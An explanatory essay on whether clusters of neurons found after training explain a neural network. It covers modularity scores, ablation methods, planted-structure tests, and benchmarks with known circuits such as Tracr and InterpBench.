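# Do groups of neurons found in a trained network explain what the network does?

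## What it means for a group of neurons to explain a network

A post-hoc decomposition of a neural network is a division of the network into parts after training has finished. The parts are usually groups of neurons, which the literature variously calls communities, clusters, modules or components. Researchers make these divisions to explain how a network gets from its inputs to its outputs, roughly as an engineer explains a radio by pointing out the tuner, the amplifier and the loudspeaker. The comparison holds only if the parts do something. Most clustering algorithms will divide any network into groups, so the existence of groups is little evidence that they explain the network, and it is hard to say what else a group needs to count as an explanation.

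An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have channels instead of single units. A channel applies one small filter across the whole image, and it counts as a neuron here. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. Nobody assigns roles to the units during training, so researchers can inspect every weight in the trained network but have no description of what it does.

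Attempts to explain networks by describing neurons one at a time have not gone well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons turned out to be "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron seems to respond to several different kinds of feature. Neuroscientists had already run into the same problem with brains. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to show how the whole system computes. Groups of neurons might be a better unit. Thousands of neurons could be reduced to a dozen groups, few enough for a person to keep in mind, and a neuron's unclear role might become clearer when it is considered with the rest of its group.

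Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Community detection, a family of algorithms from network science, performs only the first step, so the researcher still has to form and test the hypotheses.

### Turning a network into a graph

Community detection works on graphs. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them, and an edge can have a strength. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) turn a trained network into a graph by making every neuron a node. An undirected edge joins two nodes if a weight connects their neurons, and its strength is the absolute value of that weight. A small grid of weights, instead of a single weight, connects two convolutional channels,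 so the strength of their edge is the sum of the absolute values over the grid.

This recipe discards a good deal of information. A weight of +0.8, which pushes the next unit up, and a weight of −0.8, which pushes it down, yield identical edges. The graph also omits the nonlinear functions. The recipe takes little compute because it needs no data and nobody has to run the network. But this also means the graph is the same whether the network is processing cats or lorries. That is a reason for caution, because the network's behaviour depends on which units are active for a given input.

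The edges can instead be based on activity. Hod and colleagues also try the squared correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of inputs, and *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares several measures of how similarly two neurons function. A strong edge in such a graph means that two neurons behave alike, even if no weight connects them. In an ordinary layered network, no weight ever connects two neurons in the same layer.

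### Communities and the modularity score

In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman judges a division of a graph into two groups by whether fewer edges cross between them than expected by chance. The simplest method, minimizing the number of crossing edges, fails because putting every node in one group leaves no crossing edges but doesn't identify any groups. Even if that division is ruled out, the one with the fewest crossing edges often separates a single node from all the rest.

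The modularity score, written Q, puts a number on this. Newman and Girvan defined it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* as the fraction of edges that fall inside groups, minus the fraction one would expect inside the same groups if the edges landed at random. "At random" has a specific meaning here: every node keeps its degree, the number of edges it has. In a graph with m edges, the expected number of edges between a node of degree k₁ and a node of degree k₂ is k₁k₂/2m. Two busy nodes will often connect by luck, so an edge between them earns little credit. Added up group by group, the score is

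Q = sum over groups of [ (edges inside the group ÷ m) − (total degree of the group ÷ 2m)² ]

For example, two triangles joined by one edge, the bridge, form a graph with six nodes and seven edges. If each triangle is a group, six of the seven edges lie inside groups, a fraction of 0.857. Each triangle has two nodes of degree 2 and one of degree 3, so its total degree is 7 out of 14 and its chance term is (1/2)² = 0.25. The two chance terms add up to 0.5, so Q = 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. NetworkX, a Python library for analysing graphs, gives the same figure. Other divisions of this graph score lower. Q is 0 for a single group of all six nodes, about 0.12 if one end of the bridge moves to the other triangle's group, and −0.17 if every node is its own group.

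For a neural network, sums of edge strengths replace counts of edges, and the formula is otherwise the same. The algorithm then searches for the partition with the highest Q, where a partition assigns every node to exactly one group. Some algorithms optimise another quantity, such as the normalised cut, which penalises a group for the connections that leave it. There are far too many partitions to try them all, so the algorithms approximate. Newman's method builds a matrix of actual minus expected edges and divides the nodes according to the signs of their entries in its leading eigenvector. Newman tested it on a map of friendships in a university karate club that later broke in two after a dispute, and the groups it found matched the real factions exactly. Researchers hope that the pattern of connections in a neural network will likewise reveal a division of labour that nobody specified.

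Newman and Girvan typically saw modularity values from about 0.3 to 0.7 in networks with strong communities, but the maximum depends on the number of groups. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, point out that g groups of equal size can reach at most 1 − 1/g, so the two triangles score 0.357 out of a possible 0.5.

A random graph can also have a high Q, because it has so many partitions that some will happen to fit its accidents, and an algorithm that searches for the highest score will find them. *Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007) concludes that high modularity is a necessary but not a sufficient condition for significant communities. The partition with the highest Q is also not always the natural one. Suppose sixteen clusters of four nodes are arranged in a ring, with every node connected to the other three in its cluster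 and a single edge from each cluster to the next. The natural partition has sixteen communities, but *Community detection in networks* (2016) uses a ring of this kind to show that the highest Q can belong to a different partition. Q is 0.795 with sixteen groups and rises to 0.804 when neighbouring clusters are merged into eight pairs. In a large graph, a group can be too small for the score to pick out.

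### Structural and functional modules

A structural module is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to everything else. Q measures this when the edges come from weights. A functional module is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable sub-task and can be disrupted without disrupting the other modules. Each kind can occur without the other, although people tend to assume they go together. Lange and colleagues call the relationship unclear.

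Béna and Goodman describe a network whose structure can be modular without its modules having specialised functions. The network has two halves, each of which receives a picture of a handwritten digit, and the experimenter controls the number of connections between them. With roughly 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections in place (a modularity, Q, of 0.35), the halves may show little or no specialisation in their own digits, even though a wiring diagram would show two clear modules. Similarly, He and colleagues note that a full map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough, by itself, to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

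The opposite case can arise with only two neurons. Call their activations a and b, and suppose that one function of the network depends on the sum a + b and another on the difference a − b. Both functions use both neurons, so removing either neuron damages both. Yet the functions are fully separable, because subtracting the same amount from a and b can set the sum to zero without changing the difference. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) make the general point in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer while each keeps its own subspace (a set of directions in the space of activations). No grouping of neurons will find these modules, because each module involves every neuron in the layer. A failed search for groups therefore does not show that a network's functions are entangled.

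A good network also might not have clean boundaries between groups of neurons. Lange and colleagues give the example of recognising an object and locating it. In a cluttered scene, each task helps with the other, so a network that kept them strictly separate might do both worse.

### Faithful, plausible and merely accurate

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An interpretation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sentences that people find sensible, but nothing guarantees that the sentences match what the classifier computed. Jacovi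 and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

An explanation of a group of neurons can easily seem plausible without being faithful to what the network does. A person shown the images that activate a group most strongly will probably see a theme in them. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the same procedure often produces plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

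Matching the model's outputs is a different property, usually called fidelity. If the explanation can itself make decisions, as a short list of rules or a simplified network can, one can count how often its decisions agree with the original's. A poor match shows that the explanation is wrong somewhere, but a good match does not show that the explanation and the model reach their decisions in the same way. Two programs can put the same list of names into alphabetical order by different procedures, and comparing the sorted lists will not reveal which procedure either one used. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption the field relies on, but they do not defend it.

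They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, so for some inputs it will be wrong; a strictly faithful one is in their word a "unicorn". The useful question is how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. (Work on weight decomposition has a narrower sense of the word as well, for parts that add up to the original weights.)

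### Ablation, dissociation and baselines

Researchers can't tell from a network's outputs alone how it computes them, so they intervene on its internal parts. Ablation means removing or overwriting a part of the network and measuring what changes. Some researchers use the medical term "lesion". Removing part of a neural network always means overwriting it, because the next layer's calculation requires a number from every unit, and the researcher has to choose what number to use for each removed unit.

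*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common ways to replace a unit's activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation copies the activation from a run on another, randomly drawn input. Counterfactual ablation is a more careful variant that uses an input differing from the original only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with different names.

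The choice of replacement value matters because an ablation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the ablated part carried, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value itself. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 5 and 6. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training, which may cause errors even if the unit carried almost no information. The mean has the same problem for a unit that is always at either 0 or 10, where the average of 5 never occurs. A value copied from another input is at least realistic for that unit, but it can conflict with the network's other activations, for example when one group's activations fit a lorry and the rest fit a cat.

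Li and Janson propose searching for the constant that does the least damage. Any method that fills in values unrelated to the current input in effect draws constants from some distribution, so its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage beyond that minimum must therefore be due to spoofing.

Even a well-measured drop in performance does not show what the group is for. Suppose that ablating group A ruins a network's reading of digits and spares its reading of letters. Group A might be the digit module, or reading digits might just be the more fragile task, the first to fail whatever part of the network is damaged. Fragility cannot explain the results if ablating another group, B, ruins the reading of letters and spares the reading of digits. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and Saha and colleagues describe it as neuroscience's gold standard for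 establishing modularity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a related measure for language models. For each task, it takes the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own set of components and subtracts the average drop from ablating other tasks' sets. If the difference is near zero, the set may well be important but is not specific to its task.

All of these measurements need a random baseline, which is the same measurement made on something arranged by chance. For wiring, Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) and cluster the shuffled copies too. The copies have the same weights in a different arrangement, so a difference in the score must come from the arrangement. For ablation, the natural control is a random group of neurons. Removing any forty neurons from a layer does some harm, so Hod and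 colleagues compare each of their groups with 19 random ones of the same size from the same layer. A third baseline is an untrained network, which shows how much of a result the architecture produces before training.

Comparing a network with a random baseline rules out only the kind of chance that the baseline represents. Weights that cluster better than shuffled weights may still form groups that matter no more to performance than random groups do. A standard score for comparing a graph's clustering with chance can also mislead. It takes the highest modularity (Q) found for the real graph, subtracts the average highest Q for random graphs of the same size and degrees, and divides by the standard deviation of the random graphs' values. According to *Community detection in graphs* (2009), some graphs that most people would consider to have no significant communities score high, while some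 with accepted communities score very low.

### Four claims

Someone who says that groups of neurons explain a network may be making up to four claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. Non-randomness: the grouping is stronger than chance would produce.
2. Stability: the grouping reappears across training runs, settings and algorithms.
3. Functional separation: the parts do separable work.
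4. Predictive faithfulness: an account stated in terms of the parts predicts what the network will do on new inputs and under new interventions.

A network can be far from random and still have no single stable partition. The ring of sixteen clusters is far from randomly wired, and merging its clusters in pairs raises Q. But cluster 1 can pair with cluster 2 or with cluster 16, and the two resulting partitions have exactly the same score. Which one the algorithm returns depends on where it starts. A real network may have many partitions that score almost equally well but group the same neuron with different neurons.

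How much it matters that groupings differ depends on whether the algorithm or the network changed. If two reasonable algorithms divide the same network differently, at least one division is suspect as an account of the parts the network uses, unless the two describe it at different scales. If two training runs give different groupings, the two networks may just work differently, and each grouping could still be right about its own network. This disagreement counts against the method only if we again assume that networks that behave the same way also reason the same way.

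A grouping can be stable across training runs without its groups having different functions. The two halves of Béna and Goodman's network are built in, so a community detection algorithm could recover them from the pattern of connections in every run, even at levels of Q where neither half has specialised in its digit. The layers of an ordinary network are a clearer example, since they are the same in every run and every task passes through all of them.

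The gap between functional separation and predictive faithfulness is the easiest to overlook, because a double dissociation looks so much like an explanation. Suppose that ablating group A stops an image classifier from recognising dogs but not lorries, and that ablating group B does the reverse. This shows that the groups do separable work, but not that group A detects dogs. Group A might respond to fur, which almost always appeared with a dog in the test images. Both descriptions fit every ablation in the experiment, but they imply different results for a fur rug, a hairless dog, or a picture of a lorry processed with group A's activations copied from a picture of a cat. Only tests like these can decide between the descriptions, and the researcher has to state the prediction beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues include prediction in their definition of understanding a network, which is the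 ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

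## Recovering three independent networks hidden in the training data

One way to test a method for finding groups of neurons is to plant known groups, called the ground truth, and check whether the method recovers them. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) reported an early test of this kind. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), by the same researchers, refined the method and added a way to describe what each group does. They generated data with three separate networks, trained a new network on the combined data, and found three matching groups of units in every layer. However, they had planted the three networks in the process that generated the data, not in the network under study, which limits what the result shows.

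### Grouping units by their connections

Training in both papers minimises the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. At each step the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same small amount, regardless of its size. A weight that contributes nothing to accuracy therefore ends up at or near zero. The more common L2 penalty, which uses the squares of the weights, pushes a weight less as it shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights in place.

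After training, the 2018 method classifies every weight as a positive connection, a negative connection or no connection. In the planted test, a weight of 0.3 or more counts as positive and a weight of −0.3 or less as negative. Each layer then has four adjacency matrices, which are tables of zeros and ones. Two record its positive and negative connections with the previous layer, and two record its positive and negative connections with the next layer. The 2017 version used only the absolute values of the weights.

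Units in the same layer never connect to each other, so a community within a layer can't be densely interconnected, as the modularity score Q requires. Watanabe and colleagues instead group units that have similar connections to the neighbouring layers. They use a mixture model, a statistical model in which each unit belongs to one of several communities but its membership is unknown. Community c contains a share π(c) of the layer's units. For each unit in a neighbouring layer, the model also has one probability that a member of c connects to it positively and another that a member connects to it negatively.

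Neither the memberships nor the probabilities are known at the start. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) estimates them in alternation:

1. Using the current probabilities, it calculates q(k,c), the probability that unit k belongs to community c. This is proportional to π(c) times the probability that a member of c would have exactly the connections that unit k has.
2. Using these memberships, it updates the probabilities. For example, the probability that members of c have a positive connection from input i becomes the fraction of units with that connection, where each unit k counts with weight q(k,c).

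If 90 per cent of the units in community 1 and 10 per cent of those in community 2 have a positive connection from input 5, then finding that connection in a unit multiplies the odds that it belongs to community 1 rather than community 2 by nine. After 200 rounds of EM, each unit is assigned to its most probable community. EM can reach a poor solution from some starting points, so the researchers ran it 300 times and kept the result with the highest expected log likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the connections.

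### Describing each community with two vectors

The 2018 paper describes a community by how strongly each input affects it and how strongly it affects each output. To measure the effect of input i, the researchers replace that input with its average over the training data in every example. If o is a unit's original activation and o′ its activation after the replacement, the effect on community c is

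v_in(i,c) = √[ (1/n) × sum over the n examples and the units in c of (o − o′)² ]

For the effect on output j, they replace the activations of all the community's units with their averages, which is a mean ablation, and compare the output y_j with its new value y_j′:

v_out(c,j) = √[ (1/n) × sum over the n examples of (y_j − y_j′)² ]

These vectors come from interventions on the running network, so they contain information that the thresholded connections lack. But their entries have no sign, so a large effect on the output for "triangle" could mean that the community's activity makes that answer either more or less likely. The first formula also sums the changes across a community's units without dividing by the number of units, so a community can score higher just because it is larger.

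### The planted test

For the 2018 test, Watanabe and colleagues created three random networks, each with two hidden layers and 15 units in every layer. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then deleted the roughly 68 per cent that fell between −1 and 1. They fed random inputs to the three networks, added a little noise to the outputs, and joined the results into examples with 45 inputs and 45 outputs. They then trained a new network on 5,000 of these examples, with no information about which inputs and outputs belonged together.

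The algorithm divided each layer of the trained network into three communities. Most connections ran between communities that corresponded to the same original network. The two vectors showed the same pattern, with each community responding to the inputs of one original network and affecting that network's outputs.

The researchers judged the match by looking at diagrams of the connections and charts of the vectors. They did not report the share of units in the right community, an agreement score, or a comparison with shuffled weights. They also set the number of communities to three per layer in advance, so the algorithm had to find which units belonged together but not how many groups there were. All 300 runs of EM searched for communities in the one trained network they showed, so the runs don't show whether training a second network would produce the same result.

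The charts for the hidden layers are the most informative. In any network that has learned this task accurately, each output must depend only on its matching 15 inputs. So once the algorithm has grouped the inputs and outputs correctly, the charts for those layers will have three separate blocks even if the hidden units are thoroughly mixed. The hidden-layer charts could have come out differently, so they are good evidence of functional separation in this one network.

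In a harder test from the 2017 paper, Watanabe and colleagues took three original networks with one hidden layer each and added between one and ten bundles of connections, each linking a group in one network to a group in the next layer of another. The method still recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven bundles. With eight or more, some groups in the same layer shared so many connections that the method could no longer separate them. The method can therefore find groups that are not isolated from each other, as long as their connections differ.

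### Vegetable prices and diagrams

The other two experiments in the 2018 paper had no ground truth to compare the results with. In one, a network predicted the consumer price indices of taro, radish and carrot in Japan from the previous 36 months of all three. Watanabe and colleagues divided each layer into three communities and found that the output for each vegetable relied mostly on that vegetable's index one month earlier. In the first hidden layer, one community responded mainly to last month's indices, and another also responded to those from one and two years before. This is a sensible way to predict seasonal prices.

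In the other experiment, a network sorted noisy images of 20 by 20 pixels into ten kinds of diagram, such as hearts, arrows and crosses. The researchers chose ten communities per layer, and the communities' roles were much less distinct. For example, one community in the first hidden layer contributed to recognising rectangles, crosses, ribbons and pairs of lines. The researchers acknowledged that it was difficult to give each community a specific role, because several within a layer used similar parts of the image or affected similar sets of outputs. They suggested that communities with similar roles might be redundant, and that fewer communities might describe the network better.

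One community of input pixels mattered mainly for "face" and "two lines". The researchers guessed that the network chose "face" if the upper part of this region was coloured and the lower part was not, and "two lines" if both were coloured. They noted that checking this would require another method, because their vectors do not show how input values combine. Of the four claims, the vectors offer evidence about functional separation, but the guess concerns predictive faithfulness and remained untested.

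Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, acknowledged that the groupings from the earlier methods could change greatly with the number of clusters, and that there was no criterion for choosing that number. The new method groups units by their signed correlations with the inputs and outputs, and produces a tree of groupings for every possible number of clusters. On the vegetable data, the three main clusters used different information from the inputs but had similar correlations with the outputs, so they could be counted as three parts based on their inputs or as one based on their outputs. With the tree, researchers don't have to fix the number of clusters in advance, but they still have to choose which level to interpret.

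### The same function with different wiring

The planted test assumes that a network trained on data from three separate networks will itself contain three separate networks. A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function shows why this need not happen. If W₁ is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, the network computes

y = W₂W₁x

Now take any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Because Q⁻¹Q is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, inserting it between the layers leaves the function as it was:

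y = W₂W₁x = W₂(Q⁻¹Q)W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The network with weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output as the original for every possible input, but its hidden units can be entirely different. For example, suppose that two independent networks each copy one number, so that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. The separated version has one hidden unit for each number, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Choosing the matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives

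h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2

Both hidden units now connect to both inputs and both outputs. As in the earlier example with a + b and a − b, the two functions are still independent, but no grouping of the hidden units separates them.

Such mixed versions vastly outnumber the separated ones. With 45 hidden units in three groups of 15, Q has 2,025 entries that can vary. The groups stay separate only if Q, apart from reordering the units, consists of three 15-by-15 blocks with zeros everywhere else, which leaves 675 entries that can vary. A Q picked at random will almost certainly mix the groups. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, illustrate this freedom by choosing weights that make a plot of the hidden activations look like an elephant, while the network still performs its task perfectly.

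A planted test can therefore fail because the algorithm missed groups that were there or because training produced a network without them. Building the mechanism directly into the weights avoids this ambiguity.

### How far the argument applies to nonlinear networks

The derivation requires Q and Q⁻¹ to be adjacent so that they cancel, but most networks have a nonlinear function between them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. With ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, one can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, an S-shaped function, one can reorder units or flip their signs. None of these changes mixes one unit with another. For tanh networks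 that meet certain conditions, mathematicians have proved that no other changes preserve the function, so the function determines the weights up to the order and signs of the units.

Extra units bring back some of the freedom. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that in networks with one hidden layer, the known symmetries can add, duplicate or rescale hidden features without changing the function. For example, two extra units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel, so their incoming weights could come from all three planted networks. The range of possible hidden representations grows with the number of extra units until it reaches a limit.

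These results concern functions that agree on every possible input, but training only has to fit a limited set of examples. Suppose all inputs lie between −2 and 2. Then x₁ + x₂ + 4 and x₁ − x₂ + 4 are never negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the next layer can recover x₁ and x₂ exactly. The units act linearly on these inputs, so the mixing doesn't reduce accuracy. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain pairs of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Zhao and colleagues show that the invertible-matrix argument applies exactly to these pairs inside each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. The argument does not allow mixing between heads.

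Nonlinear networks do mix independent tasks in practice. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. The tasks were as separate as those in the planted test, yet ordinary training and training with an L2 penalty both produced mixed connections. Adding noise that grew with each unit's activation produced four clear groups.

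### Why this was an easy case

The L1 penalty helps because mixing makes it larger. In the two-number example, the separated network has four non-zero weights, all equal to 1. Rescaling the mixed version so that Q is a pure rotation and reflection gives it eight weights with an absolute value of about 0.707. The sum of squares is 4 in both cases, so an L2 penalty favours neither version. The sum of absolute values is 4 for the separated version and 5.66 for the mixed one, so an L1 penalty favours the separated version. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear networks with one hidden layer, minimising the sum of squared weights still leaves the hidden layer free to be rotated or reflected.

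An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee clear groups. In the deep networks of Qian and colleagues, it left so few connections that their measure of modules became unstable. Wiring can also vary when the task stays the same. In the 2017 experiments, Watanabe and colleagues trained 300 smaller networks on data from independent sources and gave each a modularity score adapted to layered networks. The networks differed in how well they separated the sources, and those with higher scores tended to make smaller errors on new data, with a correlation of −0.58 at the penalty and threshold of the main planted test. Modularity was lower overall with a weaker penalty and a lower threshold.

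Recovery was also easier because the three planted networks shared no inputs, outputs or intermediate results, and their inputs were statistically independent. A connection between them could not improve the predictions, so the penalty could remove it without reducing accuracy. When Watanabe and colleagues made the inputs strongly dependent on each other, the correlation between modularity and error vanished. It was also close to zero (−0.03) for networks trained on real statistics about Japanese municipalities.

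In most real tasks, some intermediate results are useful for several purposes. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five overlapping calculations with two numbers a and b, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). They silenced each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected, then scored how far the important weights in each layer served a single calculation. In the deepest of the three hidden layers, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced less specialisation than L1 in the deeper layers. But even with L1, the first layer was only weakly specialised, and many of its weights served several calculations. A partition puts every unit in exactly one group, so it cannot represent a part that several calculations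 share.

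## Test networks whose internal mechanism is known

If researchers plant groups only in the training data, they can't be sure the trained network contains them. A stronger test uses a system whose mechanism they already know, because they designed it or trained it under tight control. They can then compare a method's description of the parts with the actual parts.

### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

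Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a computer chip, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, accurately enough to simulate the whole chip. Engineers can explain the chip at every level, from single transistors to the registers that store numbers and the arithmetic unit that adds them. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain with three behaviours: starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

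The lesion experiment tested whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game with one transistor at a time forced to stay on.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Each of the 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game belongs to a circuit with some simple function, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. A fault in the circuit will stop only one game if, for example, the other two don't need that function before their first frame. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that these are Donkey Kong transistors, Space Invaders transistors and Pitfall transistors, and they expect that the pattern would not carry over to other games.

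This is a warning about double dissociations. If breaking transistor A stops only Donkey Kong and breaking transistor B stops only Space Invaders, the pair meets the definition of a double dissociation, and the finding is true of those two games. But calling A a Donkey Kong transistor doesn't help predict what will happen with a fourth game. The choice of behaviours is part of the problem, because every game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if an experimenter could make the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. The classes in an image-recognition task may be no better than the games, since a network need not have a separate part for each class. The type of lesion may also have mattered. A transistor that is stuck on sends false signals to its neighbours, so some of the damage could be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

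Other methods did no better. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching rates closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of those they examined had a direct role in setting it. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some components followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip computes.

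Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, also used the chip to test grouping by connections. They applied an extended stochastic block model to the region that holds three of its registers. In a standard stochastic block model, the probability that two nodes connect depends only on their groups, but this version also accounted for the distance between them. One of the resulting groups contained the transistors that store digital states, two consisted mostly of inverters, and another controlled the registers' access to a data bus. These roles are real, but the groups are types of component rather than functional modules. Sorting a radio's parts into resistors and capacitors similarly does not identify the tuner. In the 2017 paper, Jonas and Kording call the result superficially impressive and conclude that it comes nowhere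 near an understanding of the processor.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Most interpretability methods need a neural network, so they can't be tested on a chip. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers of attention heads alternate with MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons that work on each position separately. Both read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that is passed from layer to layer.

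The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these components. One example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, c, x the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into a ready-made block. Operations on single positions become MLP layers, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.
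4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable can use.
6. It merges the blocks that share a layer and writes out the weights.

We know what every part of the compiled counting program does. Each position carries 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one holds the answer. An MLP layer fills in the x marker, and an attention head then averages the markers up to the current position.

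Training would be unlikely to produce a compiled network. Its blocks are hand-made, and each variable keeps its dimensions from the first layer to the last even if only one layer uses them. Trained networks seem to use space more efficiently through superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features overlap. A person can also understand a compiled network just by reading its residual stream one dimension at a time.

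Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They froze the original weights and trained a single matrix to map the stream into fewer dimensions, penalizing changes to the final output and to each layer's output. The counting program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the originals was only about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The compiled version had recorded each token's destination by switching on one of several dimensions, but the compressed version seemed to record it as a single number. The original program was no longer an exact description of the network, even though compression had left most of the weights unchanged.

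### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that this makes the networks too unusual for tuning interpretability methods, so they trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers with known circuits, where a circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. Tracr programs supplied 85 of the circuits, and the last is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in the language model GPT-2.

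The training relies on interchange interventions, another name for resample ablation, but here they help to shape the network instead of testing it. The network runs on one input, the base, and the replacement activation comes from another, the source. Gupta and colleagues first match every component of the compiled network with a component in the same layer of the new one. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, compared with one or two in most compiled networks, so some of its components have no counterpart. For each pair of inputs, training then goes through three steps:

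1. Make the same swap in both networks, at a pair of matched components. Adjust the new network's weights to bring its output closer to the compiled network's.
2. Make a swap at a component of the new network that has no counterpart. Adjust the weights so that the output stays at the correct answer for the base input.
3. Run the new network without any swap, and adjust the weights towards the correct answer.

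In the counting program, suppose the base input is x, a, c, x and the source input is a, c, a, x. Replacing the base's x markers with the source's changes the compiled network's answers to 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. The new network must give the same answers when its matching component is overwritten, which it can do only if that component carries the same information.

An older version of the method had no second step. Networks trained without it could pass every test on their matched components even when unmatched components did part of the computation, and Gupta and colleagues found that swapping components outside the circuit often changed the output. With the second step, they trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output on all the validation data. In further tests of their 16 main models, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9 per cent of outputs, and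 usually almost none.

Replacing components with their means supported the intended circuits, but setting them to zero did not. In one model, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75 per cent of the time, possibly because the second training step only stops these components from varying in ways that affect the output. They can still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on, and zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

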